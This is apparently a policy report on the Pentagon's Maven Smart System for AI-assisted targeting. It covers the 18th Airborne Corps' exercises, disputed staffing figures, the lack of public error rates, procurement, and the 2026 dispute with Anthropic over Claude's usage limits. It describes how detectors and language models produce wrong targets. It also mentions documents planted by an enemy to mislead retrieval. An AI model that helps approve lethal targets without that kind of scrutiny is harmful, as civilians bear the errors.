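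When a detector finds, say, a rocket launcher, a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. Operations staff then check the target against the commander's objective, according to the Kentucky National Guard's account of its own artillery brigade.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript and summary of the talk, describes how a few mouse clicks turn a detection into an entry on a target board. The board's columns are headed "deliberate" (for strikes planned in advance), "dynamic" (for those at short notice), "in execution" and "complete". Another program then ranks the available aircraft and launchers by criteria the user can adjust, such as time to target, distance, fuel and munitions. The best match in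 the demonstration could reach the target in 4 minutes 23 seconds.

The user picks one and orders the strike. For army artillery, MSS sends the target and the fire order to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the Army's existing software for commanding guns and rockets. According to *Beyond Targeting*, a follow-up study for CSET (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), it does so only after a person approves. The user watches the result through drones or other sensors, and MSS stores the damage assessment. Stanley said this sequence once took hours and required eight or nine systems.

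Software therefore joins the data, draws the boxes, ranks the weapons and transmits the order, while people confirm the label, nominate the target, check that it is lawful, choose the weapon and approve the strike. However, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports from talks with Palantir staff that a force can automate parts of the platform until a person only approves the target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In one example, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile.

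The ranking criteria in these demonstrations all concern how to hit the target. Analysts, and later operations staff and lawyers, have to judge whether it is the right target. A button for rejecting labels lets analysts catch errors, but only a count of the wrong labels they accepted would show how often they miss one. The confirmation step therefore does not establish, as CSIS infers, that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

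### Exercises every three months

General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps in 2020, wanted it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". The series started that year as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement. The corps' first experiment with MSS, in August, did not go especially well, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write. In the first full exercise that December, the staff needed 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, to pass a target digitally to the unit that would fire. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, told a conference that by August 2024 they could do it in under a minute (MeriTalk, 2024).

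In each exercise the staff looked for possible targets, identified and located them, narrowed the list to lawful ones, ranked these and assigned them to firing units. The exercises started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Cogbill called the early exercises a "pickup game" because no higher headquarters had ordered them and units came with whatever equipment they had. A Marine force was the first partner from outside the Army. The Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Coast Guard joined at various times, and members of NATO took part in 2023. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) helped pay for the exercises from early that year.

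The corps held an exercise about every three months at first and now holds three a year, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. In December 2025 an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and unloading it while MSS supplied targeting data. The corps planned to take the series to Japan in 2026.

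The exercises changed the developers' idea of what they were building. Stanley said Project Maven began with the belief that giving AI to troops would be enough. At Scarlet Dragon, its staff found an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. A detector might find a vehicle in a second, but someone still had to copy the detection from one system to the next. Stanley concluded that the procedures were a bigger obstacle than the AI, which testing the detectors alone would not have shown.

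Two officers moved much of the project from intelligence analysis to artillery. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, wanted to connect intelligence work more closely with operations. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who ran the effort within the corps, was an artilleryman who also understood AI and government contracting. The change caused friction with the intelligence community, which lost money it had planned to spend on its own work.

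### How complaints became software

Engineers from the companies sat beside soldiers and marines during exercises, taught them to use MSS and noted which features they found useful or frustrating. Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on several deployments abroad. In each 90-day cycle, O'Callaghan set goals, companies wrote or changed software, and soldiers tried it in an exercise, which quickly showed what didn't work. Programmers call this approach *DevSecOps*, short for development, security and operations, because the people who write, secure and use the software work on it together continuously.

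Probasco describes one such complaint, in which soldiers told developers that an algorithm still worked but performed worse as the weather changed. The developers quickly reworked it to cope with a wider range of conditions. On other occasions, operators switched the algorithm off when they saw its accuracy fall. Many soldiers had been sceptical from the start, and one said early on, in cruder words, that the software didn't work. Probasco considers the later scepticism justified because it rested on experience of when the software failed.

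Flexible contracts made the short cycles possible. About 70% of the funding came through an Army Research Laboratory broad agency announcement, a type of open call for research proposals. This let O'Callaghan set goals instead of the fixed requirements of a conventional contract. The contractor ECS Federal recruited other firms as subcontractors and could drop them. At times several firms worked on the same task, so the corps could compare their map displays or detectors before choosing. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part, and some of her interviewees put the number as high as 70.

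Some companies worked at a loss or before they had a signed contract. Probasco sees this as a sign of commitment, and her interviews support that. But it was also a reasonable investment for firms hoping for larger orders, and she acknowledges that many startups could not have afforded it. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the project's contract management in 2022 and found it successful, but wanted the team to document its methods more thoroughly.

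### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's main finding is that the corps "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, with roughly 20 people in its own cell. She writes that the earlier cell is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

Probasco does not define performance, or give the number of targets, the time per target or any figures for the 2003 cell. The study's conclusion refers to "efficiency", and Kurilla judged the project by the efficiency of targeting, so the measure was probably some combination of speed and volume. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps also shared data from MSS. CSET and the Johns Hopkins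 Applied Physics Laboratory worked with the corps under a formal agreement, which gave them access that outsiders rarely get but also meant that the evidence of the corps' success came largely from the corps and its contractors. The study is about how people developed MSS, and Probasco deliberately left out details of a system that troops were still using.

Even the date is uncertain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the achievement in 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

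The two cells may have done different jobs. Time-critical targeting was an Air Force term for striking urgent targets at short notice. An air headquarters has to find aircraft, crews and often tankers for refuelling, whereas the corps' result mainly concerned artillery and rockets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call planning air strikes "significantly more complex", and in 2026 they still described an equivalent of MSS for that work as something to be built. The count of people is also unclear. "Benefitted from" could mean that 2,000 people worked in the cell or that it drew on a headquarters of that size. The study also doesn't explain whether the 20 include the engineers beside them, or anyone at the companies that trained the detectors.

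The 2003 cell also worked in a war against an enemy who hid and shot back, while the corps fired at practice targets. Satellites and communications had improved over two decades. Before MSS, the Army staff who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images, so some of the gain came from new data and some from replacing manual steps. To find out how much MSS itself saved, the corps would have had to run the same scenario with the same people using their old tools.

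Since retiring, O'Callaghan has described a classified study in which staff using Maven planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the usual manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that relayed a report in The Economist. A tenfold saving is still very large, but it is ten times smaller than the better-known figure. The two figures can both be right if the tasks were different, but then neither is a general measure of how much manpower MSS saves.

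Cukor, quoted by CSIS, said that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If this was true of all 2,000 people in 2003, their analysis added up to the work of 60. Even if software did all the collecting, a cell of 20 would have to do the analysis three times as fast, hand much of it to the software or leave some of it out. Cukor was speaking loosely, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But a hundredfold saving in staff probably means that people also spend less time on analysis, when they check whether a target is what it seems.

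The corps' improvement from 743 minutes to under one minute is better evidence of speed, because it compares the corps with its own earlier performance. It too is a narrow measure, covering only the time taken to pass a target to the firing unit. Neither Cogbill's remarks nor the reports of them make clear whether that includes any time spent deciding whether the target is valid.

Others who repeated the result have mostly left out these qualifications. The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* reports that Palantir used the result on an earnings call. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that MSS cut the personnel needed for the targeting cycle "to 20 from 2,000", and they look for similar savings in ammunition supply and air operations.

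### Errors in the exercises

Neither CSET study gives a rate of wrong identifications, either for the software alone or for the cell as a whole. The MORSE Corporation, part of ECS Federal's network of firms, continuously tested and evaluated the algorithms, and Cogbill said that the corps measured them every 90 days against a baseline from 2020. If those results were public, they would help establish the error rate of the detectors, though not of the whole cell.

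Published accounts of Scarlet Dragon do not mention anyone counting how many false targets the cell approved, or how many civilians it failed to notice near real targets. An exercise is the best place to count both, because the organisers can put every launcher, decoy and delivery van on the training range themselves, whereas nobody in a war has a complete list of what was on the ground.

As for bad data, the weather episode shows that soldiers could notice a failing algorithm and get it repaired. It doesn't show how many wrong labels they had accepted before they noticed, or how fast the cell worked after they switched an algorithm off. That speed matters for staffing, because a headquarters that has shrunk to 20 people because software does the searching has few people left to search by hand when the software fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include this loss of resilience among the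 risks.

They also warn that officers may check less because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything", and that commanders may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgment needs. The Army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision.

The old methods produced errors too, and MSS should prevent some of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air headquarters that keep target lists in spreadsheets, with different copies at different commands. If new information moves a building to the no-strike list, a planner with last week's copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single shared list removes that danger. Software like MSS could therefore reduce civilian harm even if reviewers became somewhat less careful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco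 conclude that the net effect depends on how well a force introduces the software and oversees its use. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it means that the time and staff saved in an exercise can't show whether MSS would reduce civilian harm overall.

Maven's use in war has not settled the question either. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed against Iran. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify what they approve.

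### Learning by doing, and testing

One strength of the corps' approach was that its soldiers tried each version within months of asking for it, so the developers did not spend years on features that nobody wanted. An officer from the Army's modernisation command who observed the series told an Army reporter that frequent events let the corps solve small problems with less stress. A tester who came once, with a fixed version and a checklist, might have approved excellent detectors even if their output still ended up on whiteboards.

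Probasco calls the exercises the operational tests within the development cycle. They partly deserve the name, since ordinary soldiers used MSS in fairly realistic conditions and with live ammunition. But the people who judged the results were also building the system. The corps wanted to be the Army's first AI-enabled corps, the companies wanted further work, and the CDAO was paying for both the exercises and the licences. Awkward questions could get less attention even if everyone was honest. The team improved the efficiency of targeting, which is what Kurilla held it to account for.

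Sean Benson, a warrant officer who works on satellite imagery for the corps, told the Department of War that he likes Scarlet Dragon because it is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". He said the corps will try an idea if it seems promising. This is a good way to invent software, but it doesn't reliably show how often the software leads people to approve the wrong target. To measure that, testers need to decide in advance what counts as an error and report the result even if the idea still seems promising.

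Defenders of the corps' method are right that frequent changes make such testing harder. Suppose independent testers planted 30 false targets in an exercise and the cell rejected them all. The testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the cell would approve fewer than about one false target in ten. To lower that limit to one in a hundred, they would need the cell to reject about 300 false targets without an error. By the time they had planted that many in live exercises, the software would have changed several times.

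Testers could get round much of this by recording the data feeds from an exercise, adding false targets and out-of-date records, and replaying them to several cells on each new version of the system. They could also remove a satellite feed or simulate cloud cover to see what happens when the data gets worse. The corps already had regular exercises, live units and a testing contractor, so this would have added little delay. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that the CDAO pay for teams of data and evaluation specialists at each major US command, which is close to the staffing this testing would need.

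Such teams would be most useful to units that never took part in Scarlet Dragon. The soldiers who noticed the effect of the weather had practised with MSS repeatedly, could consult engineers, and served under a colonel who knew the software's limits. A headquarters that receives only a licence and a short course gets the same yellow boxes, but its staff may not know when to switch them off.

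## From trial to standard system: buying the Maven Smart System for all US forces

Since May 2024 the Pentagon has been giving other headquarters the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the 18th Airborne Corps spent four years learning to use. The number of users grew about fivefold between May 2025 and September 2026. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a permanent programme and promised rigorous testing, but the Pentagon appears to have published nothing about how often MSS users approve a wrong target.

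### Ceilings, orders and budgets

Reports on MSS often mix up three kinds of figure. A contract *ceiling* is the most the government may order over the life of a contract. An *order* commits the government to buy something. A *budget request* is the amount the Pentagon asks Congress for, and Congress may give it less.

The CDAO's May 2024 contract moved MSS from prototype to production, with a ceiling of $480 million over five years. The first order was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. Palantir executives said the work would begin with the five commands responsible for the Middle East, Europe, the Indo-Pacific, North America and military transport. A separate five-year contract from the Army Research Laboratory, worth about $100 million, opened MSS to every military department, according to the trade site GovConWire.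 The Marine Corps has a service-wide licence.

In May 2025 officials raised the ceiling of the CDAO's contract to nearly $1.3 billion, saying they expected more demand. (CSIS's account differs slightly, saying MSS work joined that contract only in the autumn.) That summer the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that replaced 75 separate contracts and covers all the company's products.

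| Date or fiscal year | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million | Ceiling of the CDAO's contract, over five years |
| May 2024 | $153 million | First order under that contract |
| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | Raised ceiling of the same contract, through 2029 |
| Summer 2025 | $10 billion | Ceiling of the Army's agreement, over up to ten years |
| 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending on Mission Command Applications |
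| 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending on Mission Command Applications |
| 2027 | Over $2 billion | Request for Mission Command Applications, including over $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS |
| 2027 | $2.3 billion | Request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network together |
| 2028 to 2031 | Over $1.9 billion a year | Planned requests for Mission Command Applications |

The Mission Command Applications budget line pays for MSS licences, engineers who connect new data sources, cloud computing, and other firms' applications that run on the platform. Its planned spending for 2025 and 2026 totals about $343 million, based on the yearly figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). That is roughly a quarter of the $1.3 billion ceiling, and not all of it was for Palantir. Commands may also have bought licences from their own budgets, and the Pentagon classifies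 further details of Project Maven's intelligence funding, so the full total is not public.

The often-quoted $2.3 billion comes from the Department of War's budget *Overview* (2026). That figure includes the Joint Fires Network, a targeting network that began as a prototype for Indo-Pacific Command, and presumably overlaps with the $2 billion request. Either figure is a very large increase on 2026. The $1.5 billion for MSS in 2027 is more than the CDAO's contract allowed over five years, which may partly explain why Feinberg moved the purchasing to the Army's much larger agreement.

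### A hundred thousand users

MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to the war against Iran. But Palantir had already claimed that the number of users was doubling every six months. At that rate, 20,000 users would have become about 50,000 by January and 127,000 by September, so growth was just as fast before the war and may have slowed a little since.

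Many of these people never choose a target. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, described the Pentagon's work to bring supply chains, budgets and unit readiness into MSS. The published totals don't separate officers who approve strikes from staff who check fuel stocks, or daily users from people who logged in once. The number of people who vet and approve targets would be far more useful than these totals for planning training or tests.

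Stanley also said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, but the article doesn't name them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed large data-sharing projects at eight commands in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). It is unclear how many of these MSS has displaced, though at least the Joint Fires Network continues. Closing old systems saves money and spares analysts from copying data between screens, but it also removes the tools that a headquarters would fall back on if MSS failed. A command should therefore practise working without MSS before it gives up the older systems.

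### The Feinberg memo

Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 gave officials almost two dozen instructions to complete by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. MSS was to become a program of record by then. Within 30 days, the CDAO was to take over its administration and oversight from NGA, the mapping and imagery agency. All MSS contracts were to move to the Army's enterprise agreement.

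The Pentagon's research and engineering office was to take over from NGA as *authorising official*, the body that approves software to run on a military network and accepts the security risks. Stanley has called these approvals a bottleneck, and the Pentagon is trying out AI to speed them up. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a rushed transition probably left "a lot of flaws" in security.

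The move to the CDAO simplified an awkward division of labour. Since 2022 the CDAO had paid for the licences and managed the text functions, while NGA produced the computer-vision models. Putting one office in charge of the whole platform should make it easier to find out who decided what. However, published accounts of the memo describe a transfer of MSS itself and don't mention the detectors that supply its yellow boxes. If NGA still builds the detectors, responsibility for a wrong label is still divided between the two organisations.

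Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create "clear lines of accountability". Budget officials used almost the same words that spring, but wrote that the money would "establish" the standards, which suggests they did not yet exist.

Program-of-record status could still help. Briefing papers that GAO summarised describe these programmes as having established benchmarks for cost, schedule and performance, so the Pentagon will have to decide how to measure MSS's performance. If the benchmark is the time from detection to strike, or the number of users, the programme could meet it while reviewers let more errors through. A benchmark for the share of planted false targets that staff approve would give managers a reason to measure those errors.

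It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public confirmation that it has completed MSS's transition to a program of record. In one sense MSS had that status from the start, since officials cited the transition to justify the 2027 budget request. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in August that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". A delay would not necessarily have broken Feinberg's instructions, because he had let the research and engineering office change the timetable if a task threatened to disrupt delivery to troops.

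It has become harder to learn who runs the programme. In August, DefenseScoop named Colonel Molly Solsbury as its director. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said she had left the post by late November. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm this or name a successor. The source suggested that several other senior jobs were empty. On 13 November the Pentagon had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. MSS stays with the renamed office, whose new website lists only two leaders. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". The missing name is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's promise of accountability, although Congress may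 know more than the public does.

No operational test report on MSS appears to be public, nor does any figure for how often its users approve false targets. DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands about the transition. Northern Command expected no disruption and Transportation Command had no concerns, but most of the others declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of conditions in which detectors fail would help an enemy hide. But officials could disclose who tested MSS, how many people took part and how many false targets they approved, without revealing which camouflage worked.

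Officials have been more open about volume. Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours as before. The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting team processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and its officials believed more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. These figures measure output, so strikes on the wrong buildings would raise them too.

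Emelia Probasco, who studied the corps' exercises, called Feinberg's timetable aggressive and said Maven was growing "because people like it". She is probably right about why it has spread. Users' approval is good evidence that MSS saves them work, but much weaker evidence about mistakes, because an officer who approves a wrong target may never find out it was wrong.

### From one corps to every command

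The 18th Airborne Corps had engineers beside its soldiers and an exercise every few months, but most new users will have neither. Photographs published with DefenseScoop's articles show National Guard officers in a class on MSS in Arlington, Virginia, in February 2026. To teach people when to distrust the software, such a course would have to include recorded cases of the software failing.

The corps' knowledge has also been slow to spread. GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands and reviewed Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's wider plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. MSS is now central to that plan. The CDAO had run 12 experiments for it, about one every three months, but GAO found that the organisers often gathered lessons without sharing them widely. Officials of the 18th Airborne Corps said that a lack of documented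 guidelines made it hard for other organisations to repeat the corps' results. A staff that starts using MSS today may therefore have to find out for itself that a detector gets worse in a certain kind of weather.

More broadly, GAO criticised the Pentagon for having no framework to guide spending on joint command and control or to measure progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed. GAO recommended such a framework, a way to share lessons, and a plan for the obstacles that no office was addressing. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations. It partly agreed with the framework, arguing that its existing reviews of related programmes would give the defense secretary the necessary information. GAO's website lists all three recommendations as open. Making MSS the standard system answers part of the criticism, because commands no longer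 need to build rival platforms, but giving them all the same licence does not pass on what the corps learned.

The data behind the display also differ from place to place. Because a detector's precision depends on how common real targets are, each command needs to measure it on its own imagery before its officers decide how much to trust an alert. The officers also need to know which version of MSS they have. In August, a Pentagon official did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether all the commands could use the newest technologies in MSS.

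Access rights create a less visible problem. Command-and-control data are often highly classified, and some are marked as closed to all foreigners. GAO found that such markings are difficult to change even when they are too strict. It also noted that if Australia and Japan have each agreed to share data with the United States but not with each other, they can't join the same data-sharing network. Suppose one report says that a warehouse stores missiles, and a more restricted one says that a charity moved in last year. An officer cleared only for the first would see no conflict and have no reason to object. MSS could reduce this danger by warning users that it is withholding relevant material, though the warning itself might reveal a secret source.

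A faulty software update affects one targeting cell if only one corps uses the software, but it can affect every command that shares a platform. During a recent deployment, the corps developed 62 updates in ten months, about one every five days. Suppose an update raises a detector's false-positive rate from 5% to 6% in an area with 9,900 objects that are not targets. The detector will produce 99 more false alerts, and reviewers who wrongly approve one in ten false alerts will approve about 10 of them. If all 11 combatant commands install the update and have similar workloads, their reviewers will wrongly approve about 110 more alerts in total.

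A single command would struggle to notice such a small change, but a central office that pooled rejected alerts from all commands could notice it and send out a correction just as quickly. A common system has this advantage only if someone is assigned to look for such changes. The CDAO could also release each update to one command first and compare its results with the others'.

When something goes wrong, investigators will have more parties to question than they would have had in the corps. The mistake might be in a detector, Palantir's software, another firm's application, or a record the command itself imported. The Pentagon's budget pays for outside companies to build and field applications on MSS, so the system that testers approved in spring may have different components by autumn. The platform would have to store the versions of the software and data behind each recommendation, and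 the contracts would have to specify who repairs what.

### Depending on one supplier

A common platform has large benefits. In GAO's report, Central Command officials said military planners used to collect information from operational and logistics planners separately, then combine it in documents and slides. After the CDAO connected two large data systems, users could see supply problems with a plan immediately and adjust it. Officers who move between commands also no longer have to learn a new system each time, and everyone can work from one no-strike list.

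The drawback of buying MSS for all US forces is dependence on Palantir. Officials from several organisations told GAO that the Pentagon could become locked in to certain suppliers, unable to switch without heavy costs, rework or inconvenience. They based this on the CDAO's use of one contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO does not name the product, but the description fits MSS. GAO had earlier found that lock-in can significantly raise the price of software licences. Proprietary interfaces between programs also make switching harder, although CDAO officials said that they had improved this across their suppliers.

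Stanley responds that licensing is better than owning because the company does the development and the Pentagon can ask for changes throughout the licence period. In 2024 the CDAO also started Open DAGIR, a programme under which the government wants to license applications from many firms and connect them to shared infrastructure. Palantir says its software accepts a choice of AI models, and it has published examples of other firms' detectors supplying data to MSS. The Pentagon had relied on a single company for language models, and in 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said it would never again be "single-threaded with any one model".

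These answers mostly concern the components that run on the platform. If the Pentagon can change a detector or a language model inside MSS, it depends less on the maker of that component but just as much on the maker of MSS. This dependence gets harder to reverse each year, as more staff learn the software and commands retire older systems. Because the Pentagon licenses the software, the company also keeps most of the knowledge of how it behaves, which matters when a command wants to find out why it showed a wrong target.

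The Pentagon can keep some independence from its supplier without building a rival system. To do so, it needs to hold its target records, labels and logs in formats that other software can read, and to have the right to run its own tests and publish the results. The CDAO could also compare suppliers, as the 18th Airborne Corps did. Each year, it could replay a recorded exercise through MSS and at least one competing product, and count the false targets that staff approve with each.

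## Language models in targeting software: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace the language model in MSS while US forces were using the platform in a war. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text until it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. The one in MSS was Claude, from the US company Anthropic. The Pentagon dropped it over a disagreement about contract terms, not because of its record in targeting. The lawsuits that followed made public much about how a supplier's rules work inside a classified system.

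### What the model does in MSS

A language model can process written reports as well as the labels that detectors produce, so staff can search both by asking questions in ordinary English. In the warehouse example, an officer might ask which buildings near the airfield have had truck traffic at night this month. The software typically retrieves records that seem relevant, passes them to the model with the question, and displays the reply. The model can also run other programs, such as a map search, if developers have connected it to them.

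Palantir connects language models to MSS through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes several of the platform's tools. In Maven Threads, users upload documents and ask for an analysis. Maven Agent Studio gives them assistants with access to their organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets them build small functions that use a language model, with no coding required. A headquarters could use it, for example, to turn each incoming report into a table row listing a place, a date and a type of object.

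Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and propose courses of action. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use Claude in MSS to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

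An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without explaining how they were measured. The figures cover only speed, and language models can introduce kinds of error that computer-vision detectors don't make.

### Errors in fluent text

A language model's mistakes are harder to notice than an image detector's because they appear in well-formed sentences. When a detector raises a false alert, a reviewer can look at the picture and see that the "missile launcher" is a crane.

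The best-known error is the invented fact, or *hallucination*. If an officer asks when analysts last checked the warehouse, the model may give a date that appears in none of the reports, because it generates plausible wording and a date fits at that point in the sentence. The model may also leave out the one report that contradicts the others. The reviewer then sees nothing on the screen to question, much as when a detector misses a target.

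Answers also vary with the wording of the question. The software can retrieve different reports for "What evidence is there that the enemy stores missiles here?" than for "What is this building used for?", and the first question is more likely to produce a one-sided answer. Many systems also add some randomness, so two officers who type the same question may get different answers.

A language model's fluent summary can hide weak evidence. It can turn three reports that all repeat one informant into "multiple sources confirm", or leave out an analyst's "possibly". In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn that operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

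Even a low error rate can put false statements in many target folders. Suppose a model drafts folders with 20 factual statements each, and 1% of the statements are false. If the errors are independent, about 18% of the folders contain at least one. At 340 targets a day, the average pace of the Iran campaign, that would be about 60 folders a day. Most of the errors would be harmless, such as the wrong name for a unit, but reviewers would have to check 6,800 statements a day to find the few harmful ones.

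Kane and Chaudhry cite much higher error rates from HalluLens, a general benchmark. Models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about MSS, partly because the benchmark dates from early 2025 and its results are for older models. It also requires models to answer short questions from memory, whereas software like MSS supplies them with documents. That should reduce invention, but the documents can cause other errors if they conflict, are years old or were planted by an enemy. A general benchmark also counts all errors equally, although a wrong building matters more in targeting than a wrong birthday.

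Tests on realistic military tasks would be far more informative, and the Pentagon runs some. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its responses with baselines and with people's answers. The order gives no scores, and such scores would measure only the model's performance, not that of the people using it.

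### From the first contract to the ban

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put a model on those networks, and for more than a year Claude was the only language model in MSS. In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

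Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot portal. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a *supply chain risk*, a legal category that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or it might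 invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The district court later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The war with Iran began the day after these orders, and US forces used Claude in it through MSS.

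These are the main events since then, according to the district court's order, Kane and Chaudhry, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the presidential order, Hegseth's directive and one designation |
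| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 1 May | The Pentagon raises the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on almost all its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

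There were two lawsuits because the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. The California court considered a law that Congress first passed in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. It ruled that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage, and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. It also cited an email that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei the day after the designation. Michael wrote of the contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

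In a case under a 2018 law on supply chain security, the DC Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

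Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the label. But unpredictability doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its replacements, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining reason is distrust, and the courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had good grounds for it.

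The Washington ruling is enough to keep Claude out of military systems, whatever happens in California. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. The request for a rehearing was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because that court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

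### Who should set the limits

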